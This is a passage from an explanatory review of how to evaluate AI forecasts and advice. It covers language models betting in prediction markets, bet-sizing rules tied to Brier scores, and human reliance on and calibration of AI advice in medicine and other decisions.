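| GPT-5.5 | 11.1 | 55 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.6 | 73 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |

According to the paper's abstract, all four models lost money when they bet against the market. Grok actually made a profit on its five such bets, but five is too few to show skill.

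The calibration figures cover the outcome each model rated most likely, which is often not the one it bet on. All four models were underconfident in these top picks, which happened more often than predicted. Because the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss add up to one, the other two outcomes together must have happened less often than predicted. Claude placed most of its bets on draws and underdogs, where the models were overconfident. It also tended to stake more when its confidence was lower.

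Favourites priced at around a 62% chance also won 78% of the time in this tournament, and a flat $100 bet on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models made. Grok and GPT-5.5 may therefore have profited because favourites did well that month.

### How a better forecast can lose money

Betting badly can turn an accurate forecast into a loss. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, give an example with three possible outcomes:

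| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 0.10 | 5% |
| B | 39% | 0.89 | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0.01 | 85% |

The forecast is poor, but it has a better expected Brier score than the prices, mainly because B is badly overpriced and the forecast is closer to B's true probability. A bettor who bets only on the largest disagreement between forecast and price buys A for 10 cents when it is worth 5, and loses half the stake on average.

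The Kelly criterion can fail too. It sets stakes to maximize the long-run growth of the bettor's money, assuming the forecast is true. In another example, the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, the prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecast again beats the prices on the Brier score, but Kelly betting returns only 72 cents per dollar on average.

On a single yes-or-no question, if a forecast has a better expected Brier score than the market price, betting on the side it favors always has a positive expected profit. Across many questions, whether a better Brier score leads to a profit also depends on the size of each bet. Suppose every contract costs 50 cents. On 90 questions the forecast is 51% and the true chance is 47%, and on another ten the forecast and the true chance are both 70%. The forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score than the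 market overall. On average, buying one contract on each question loses 90 × 3 cents and gains 10 × 20 cents, a net loss of 70 cents. Buying one contract per percentage point of disagreement gains $37.30 on average, because each of the ten good bets is 20 times the size of each losing one.

### Score gap, divergence and liquidity loss

Gu and colleagues prove that the second of these rules, betting in proportion to the disagreement, turns any advantage in Brier score into expected profit if trading costs are small enough. For a forecast $p$, a price $q$ and a true chance $p^*$, buying $2(p-q)$ contracts, with a negative number meaning No contracts, earns on average

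$$\underbrace{(q-p^*)^2-(p-p^*)^2}_{\text{score gap}} + \underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{divergence}} - \text{liquidity loss}.$$

The score gap is positive if the forecast scores better than the price. Divergence is the squared difference between the forecast and the price, so it is never negative. Liquidity loss is the extra cost when a purchase pushes up the price.

In the opening example, the score gap is −0.04 and the divergence is 0.04, so the profit is zero. An inaccurate forecast can even make money. Yang and colleagues consider an event with a 60% chance and a price of 50 cents. A forecast of 90% is less accurate than one of 45%, but it is above the price, as the true chance is. Its score gap is −0.08 and its divergence is 0.16, so betting on it gains 0.08. Betting on the 45% forecast loses 0.01.

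Other proper scores have their own betting rules. For the logarithmic score, the number of contracts is proportional to $\log p - \log q$. Gu and colleagues also show that, for a given score, no essentially different rule guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecast beats the price. The guarantee doesn't mean that the rule maximizes profit or limits risk, and believing that the forecast is better isn't enough for the guarantee to hold.

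### Tests of the betting rule

Gu and colleagues applied these rules to 94,453 past forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt. The simulation used recorded prices for buying Yes and No but assumed that purchases didn't change those prices. With the Brier rule, the returns, as a percentage of the money spent, broke down as follows.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return | 95% interval |
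|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 | +17 to +43 |
| GPT-5.5 (one of three prompts) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 | +2 to +33 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 | −8 to +7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 | −13 to 0 |

Five of the 18 clearly beat the market's score, and all five made money. GPT-5.4 resembles the opening example because its forecasts were worse than the prices by an amount almost exactly equal to its divergence.

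The same forecasts gave very different returns under other rules. These figures follow from the differences that Gu and colleagues report:

| Betting rule | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to disagreement | +29% | +27% |
| Equal bets on every contract | +2% | +4% |
| More on small disagreements | −5% | −2% |
| Only the largest disagreement in each event | −19% | −13% |
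| Kelly criterion | −100% | about +1,250% |

Only the bet sizes differ within a column, so the losses there come from sizing. The Kelly results are too erratic to show much, because this version reinvested winnings and allowed borrowing to bet more than the available money.

Gu and colleagues then let Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi with real money for 26 days. It turned $200 into $360.67, a return of 80%, but without the three best and three worst trades the return was 24%. A single market about US oil reserves made $45.65 of the profit. Only 236 of the 396 orders found a seller, and fees came to $26.31. The agent also sold some contracts before the events were decided, so part of the profit came from price changes. The pilot shows the rule can work with real trading costs, but it was too short to establish a lasting advantage. Kagan works at Kalshi Research, and Kalshi runs the exchange used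 in the pilot.

### Calibration and profit by size of disagreement

You can't tell from an overall ECE whether a forecast is worth betting on. In an earlier set of results from Gu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 1.3 points and lost 4.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 1.1 points and gained 17.5%. The two models were given different numbers of questions, and each return is from whichever of three betting rules did best for that model, which makes both returns look better.

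The results for large disagreements are much more informative. If forecast and price differ by at least 70 points, the model must give its chosen side at least a 70% chance. In the table, the seven models that lost money overall had an average ECE of 2.4 points, and the two that made money averaged 1.4 points.

| Disagreement | Stated chance of winning | Losing models: bets won | Return | Profitable models: bets won | Return |
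|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 points | at least 50% | 16% | −17% | 18% | +26% |
| 70–90 points | at least 70% | 7% | −57% | 11% | +198% |
| 90 points or more | at least 90% | 16% | +192% | 3% | +76% |

Both groups were overconfident by at least 59 points when they disagreed with the price by 70 to 90 points. These bets were too rare to affect the overall ECE much. Some of them still made money, because the contracts were so cheap that a few wins paid for many losses. A report on a forecaster therefore needs both calibration and profit at each level of disagreement. For example, with all contracts at 50 cents:

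| Disagreement | Bets | Stated chance | Won | Signed gap | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 600 | 53% | 52% | −1 point | +2 cents |
| 10 points | 300 | 60% | 54% | −6 points | +4 cents |
| 25 points | 100 | 75% | 40% | −35 points | −10 cents |

Buying one contract per question makes $14 in total. Buying one contract per point of disagreement loses $94, because the bettor buys 25 contracts on each of the worst questions and loses $250 on them in total. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the forecasts have a worse Brier score than the prices. The bettor could skip the questions with the largest disagreements, but would need to test that cutoff on new questions.

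At prices near 50 cents, such a report needs about 600 independent bets at each level of disagreement to estimate the profit per contract to within 4 cents, and contracts on the same event aren't independent. Splitting the results by price also helps, because *TimeSeek* (2026) finds that models perform best relative to the market when the price is near 50 cents and worst when traders are nearly certain, though the paper doesn't present this as a tested trading rule.

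### Separating bad forecasts from trading costs

A bettor can find the source of a loss by recalculating the profit in steps:

1. Buy one contract per bet at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices. A loss here comes from the forecasts.
2. Use the prices actually on offer. The change is the cost of the spread. If Yes costs 42 cents and No costs 62, a forecast between 38% and 42% justifies no bet at all.
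3. Apply the real bet sizes. The change is the effect of sizing.
4. Keep only the orders that went through, at the prices paid. The change reflects limited liquidity and which orders found a seller.
5. Subtract the fees.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) isolates the effects of bet selection and sizing by replaying an agent's past Polymarket decisions under different betting rules, keeping the forecasts and prices the same. Only 44 of the agent's decisions could be replayed as trades, so the paper's test design is more useful than its results.

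In the World Cup test, the bookmaker's prices for the three outcomes added up to about 1.05, so a bettor with no advantage would lose roughly 5% of the money staked. That margin accounts for less than a third of Claude's 18% loss. The rest came from its choice of bets, their sizes and luck, but 73 bets are too few to show how much each contributed.

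## Testing decision support when people choose which advice to follow

If a bettor trades whenever forecast and price differ, a tester can apply that rule to old cases. People who take advice from a model rarely have such a rule. A doctor might weigh the model's suggestion against a conversation with the patient, then follow it in one case and not in the next. A tester can't rerun that judgment, so the test has to record what people do.

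### Which advice counts as acted on

Suppose a hospital's software suggests a diagnosis for every scan. The radiologist consults the advice on some scans and ignores it on others. The advice counts as followed if the radiologist's final diagnosis matches it, and as decisive only if the radiologist would otherwise have given a different diagnosis.

A published calibration figure usually covers all the advice the software shows. To judge how far to trust a diagnosis that the software supported, a reader needs the figure for the advice the radiologist followed. A prospective buyer needs to look at the decisive advice, because the diagnosis would have been the same without the rest.

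Accuracy can differ between these groups in either direction, because people know things the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 80%, and 800 of them are right. A user rejects half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. That leaves 760 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 88% of the accepted answers are right.

Another user answers the 600 easy questions alone and follows the model only on the 400 hard ones. The model is right on 540 of the easy questions but only 260 of the hard ones, so 65% of the answers this user follows are right. That may still be better than the user could do alone, but 140 of the answers they follow are wrong, when the model's stated confidence implied that 80 would be.

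Bayes' rule covers both users. If $F$ means that the user follows the answer,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid F)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid F)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\Pr(F \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(F \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

The model gives four right answers for every wrong one. The first user follows 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, which raises the ratio of right to wrong among the answers followed to 7.6. The second follows 32.5% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, which lowers it to 1.9.

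### Measuring reliance

To find out which advice changes people's decisions, researchers ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) points out that a case provides no information about reliance if the first decision already matches the advice. Suppose two people each end up agreeing with the advice on 90 of 100 cases. One agreed on those 90 from the start and never changed an answer. The other agreed on 50 at first and switched on 40 of the other 50, so only the second person relied on the advice.

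Von Felten and colleagues use two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct when the advice is right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that people keep when the advice is wrong.

Someone who always adopts the advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, someone who never adopts it scores 0 and 1, and a perfect judge of advice scores 1 on both. With more than two options, the person and the model can choose different wrong options, and neither measure counts those cases.

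*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, the AI gave right advice that contradicted the person's first decision, and people adopted that advice 34% of the time. In another 13%, it gave wrong advice that contradicted the first decision, and people rejected that advice 80% of the time. Assuming that people kept a first decision when the advice supported it, these averages imply roughly the following accuracy for each group.

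| Advice | Share of all cases | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | 100% | 77% |
| Agreed with the first decision | 66% | 85% |
| Contradicted the first decision | 34% | 62% |
| Contradicted it and changed the decision | 10% | 73% |
| Matched the final decision | 76% | 83% |

An AI that stated 77% confidence every time would have been calibrated over all its advice, but 6 points underconfident on the advice people followed and 4 points overconfident on the advice that changed their decisions. When the advice contradicted them, people were better than chance at choosing which advice to follow, but they were too reluctant to change their minds. In about 14% of all cases they ignored correct advice that would have fixed an error, and in under 3% they gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

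### Whether calibrated confidence changes what people do

People could choose better if a model's stated confidence indicated which advice to trust. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibrating that confidence affects what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers, with small bonuses for good decisions. Isotonic regression cut the model's ECE from 8.9 to 0.8 points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

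Calibrating the model's predictions hardly changed people's trust in the model or the correlation between its predictions and their actions. The correlation rose significantly when Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. This adjustment deliberately miscalibrates the displayed figures. For example, if people treat 90% as if it were 80%, the display shows 90% when the true chance is 80%.

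This is weak evidence that calibration doesn't matter. Each version had only 30 to 35 participants, and the original calibration errors were modest. Correlation also doesn't measure whether people made good decisions. If a model overstated every probability by 10 points and people raised their ratings accordingly, the correlation would stay the same, but people would cancel too many activities.

Other results suggest that people don't simply take confidence at face value. In question answering, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answer, though the quality of its explanations made a substantial difference. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) suggests that showing an AI as more confident than it is can improve joint performance. That would make sense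 if people otherwise ignore too much good advice, as they did in Berger and colleagues' data.

With enough feedback, people can correct for miscalibration themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right in 50 trials, based only on its stated confidence, and told them the answer after each trial. The AI was right half the time for every group. Its confidence was centred for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. For the fourth group it was reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

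| AI's confidence | Wrong answers accepted, early trials | Wrong answers accepted, late trials | Right answers accepted, late trials | Accuracy of accepted answers, late trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 48% | 18% | 90% | 83% |
| Too high | 62% | 19% | 92% | 83% |
| Reversed | 68% | 35% | 73% | 68% |

By the end, people with the overconfident AI chose as well as those with the centred one. But 44% of the reversed group failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% of each other group. The task was also unusually easy to learn, because an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the confidence alone, and participants found out within seconds whether each piece of advice was right. Few users of real systems get such quick and complete feedback.

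The best display also depends on whether people will later have to decide without the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw calibrated probabilities, and the third saw only its yes-or-no predictions.

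Only the group shown the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The miscalibration penalty in its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, mainly because participants gave fewer probabilities near 0 and 1. Its accuracy did not improve more than the other groups' accuracy. The test measured unaided judgment, so it doesn't show that an overcautious display leads to better decisions while the AI is available.

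### Helping people reject wrong advice

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared other kinds of help. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

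In two more studies, each participant answered ten questions, and the researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six. The results below are for 80 people who answered logic questions from a law-school admission test.

| Help in addition to the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
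| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for every option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. On the visual puzzles, with 100 people, participants recovered from wrong answers least often when they saw a language model's explanations (16.2%) and most often when they saw probabilities (37.5%). Those differences were not statistically significant, and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI models.

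Neither of these larger studies asked participants to decide before seeing the advice, so those who agreed with a right answer may not have relied on it. The puzzle study at least had an unaided group, which got only 24.6% right, but the logic study had none, so we can't tell how many of its participants would have found the right answers alone.

A more radical solution is to stop asking people to judge advice. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI decide independently and that a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. In simulations using existing decisions, this was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, about twice as often as people given advice adopted correct advice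 that contradicted them. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people given advice. The method therefore works best when the AI is usually right.

### When the model favours one answer

The pattern of a model's errors can matter as much as their number. Von Felten and colleagues gave 46 people lists of symptoms and asked whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on about 90% dengue cases. Participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so the models appeared equally accurate.

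| Training data | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Mostly dengue | 0.12 | 0.75 |

With the dengue-heavy model, people kept more of their right answers but rarely accepted a correction. They still gave up 25% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and corrected only 12% of their wrong answers when it was right. Despite their higher self-reliance, they were therefore more likely to switch to wrong advice than to right advice.

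The experiment may exaggerate how badly people judged the models' advice. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, so participants had a good reason to doubt a model that kept suggesting it, even when the model was right. Both models were also wrong on half of the cases shown, far more often than in ordinary testing, where their accuracy was 82% and 73%.

Over time, participants using the dengue-heavy model also chose dengue more often before they saw its advice. This makes reliance harder to measure, because testers use first decisions to estimate what people would do without the model, and earlier advice may already have changed how they judge new cases. Testers can check for this by comparing first decisions with those of people who have never used the model.

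### Human-aligned calibration

Many people in the experiment by Li and Steyvers failed to learn that higher confidence meant a worse answer. The same can be true of a calibrated model on some of its users' cases. Suppose a model estimates each patient's chance of benefiting from a treatment at 40% or 60%, and a doctor who has examined the patient is either doubtful or hopeful. Treatment is worthwhile if the chance of benefit is above 50%.

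| Doctor's view | Would benefit, model states 40% | Would benefit, model states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Hopeful | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The model is calibrated, because 80 of the 200 patients given a 40% chance of benefit would benefit, as would 120 of the 200 given 60%. But a hopeful doctor should treat at 40% and not at 60%. With the best rule, the doctor decides correctly for 270 of the 400 patients. A doctor who never trusts a higher figure less than a lower one can decide correctly for at most 260.

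Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, build on a theory of this problem that they published in 2023. Write $h$ for the person's own confidence that the outcome will be "yes", before seeing the model's figure, and $b$ for the model's confidence in "yes". The model is aligned with the person if

$$\Pr(\text{yes} \mid h, b) \le \Pr(\text{yes} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'.$$

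This means that when neither confidence falls, the true chance doesn't fall either. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition. In the example it is 30 points, because at a stated 60% the doubtful doctor's patients benefit 75% of the time and the hopeful doctor's 45%.

If a model is aligned, there is always an optimal rule in which the person trusts higher figures more. Calibrating the model separately at each level of the person's own confidence is enough to align it. In the example, the model would then output 20% or 75% when the doctor is doubtful and 60% or 45% when the doctor is hopeful. This is a form of the multicalibration described earlier, with groups based on what the person believes, so the model needs the doctor's view as an input before it produces a figure.

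Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the theory with 703 people in a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same calibrated AI, but the researchers varied its alignment by controlling which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, participants tended to see misleadingly few red cards when the pile had more of them than the AI's probability implied.

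When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often. Alignment can't explain all of this difference, because the cards were also less misleading in those groups. A fourth group provides a cleaner test of alignment because it saw the same kind of misleading cards as the least aligned group, but with AI figures recalibrated for different levels of participants' confidence. The recalibration cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved people's final guesses by only about 2 points. For people whose first guess was wrong, even this small gain was uncertain.

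Alignment should also make it easier to learn when to trust a model. With four levels of human confidence and 100 levels of AI confidence, a user with no other knowledge must learn 400 combinations. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment the best rule needs only one threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of human confidence, or four in this case.

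Regret here is the total payoff a learner loses compared with someone who already knows the best rule. With $H$ levels of human confidence, $B$ levels of AI confidence and $T$ decisions, regret in the worst case grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{HBT}$. Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, which doesn't depend on $B$. On data from two earlier experiments with people, the algorithm could still do better than one that didn't assume alignment, even though alignment was imperfect. But these learners were algorithms, and people may learn differently. The result also requires the user to find out the right answer after every decision, whatever they chose.

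### Evidence from medicine

In hospitals, a model can also pass its uncertain cases to a clinician. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. The main model, which combines health records with chest X-rays, had an average ECE of only 2.1 points, but rejecting the most uncertain cases lowered its AUROC from 0.739 to 0.705, averaged over conditions and rejection thresholds.

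Lechuga López and colleagues blame severe miscalibration among patients who have a condition, which they say the overall ECE hides. Their figures don't establish this, because the figures group patients by whether they had the condition. For one group of upper respiratory diseases, which affected 6.3% of patients in the training data, the health-record model can be compared with one that gives every patient a 6.3% risk.

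| Model | Overall ECE | Error, patients with the condition | Error, patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 1.0 points | 91.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Always states 6.3% | 0 points | 93.7 points | 6.3 points |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated and still has an error of almost 94 points among patients with the condition. Any model that can't identify the few patients who have a rare disease will have an error that large among them. Selecting cases by their outcome makes good forecasts look bad, as judging a rain forecaster only on dry days would. A fair check of calibration by condition would group patients by predicted risk.

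Another likely cause of the fall in AUROC is that the model rejects patients whose predicted risk is closest to 50%. For a rare condition, these tend to be the patients most likely to have it, so most accepted patients have a very low predicted risk. For strokes and related conditions, which affected 8% of patients, AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.560, although ECE was only 0.9 points. For acute kidney failure, which affected 32%, AUROC rose from 0.761 to 0.804.

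Sending likely stroke patients to a doctor is sensible, so a low AUROC among the remaining patients doesn't prove the system is unsafe. A hospital would also want to know how many strokes the model missed among those remaining patients, and whether doctors had time for the patients referred to them.

The study used existing records, with no clinicians making decisions, so it can't show how well calibrated a model is on the alerts they follow. To measure that, a hospital would need to record each alert's stated risk, the clinician's assessment before seeing it, whether they opened it, and what they did next. Someone unaware of the alert would also need to judge whether the patient had the condition at the time. Later outcomes are a poor substitute because treatment can change them.
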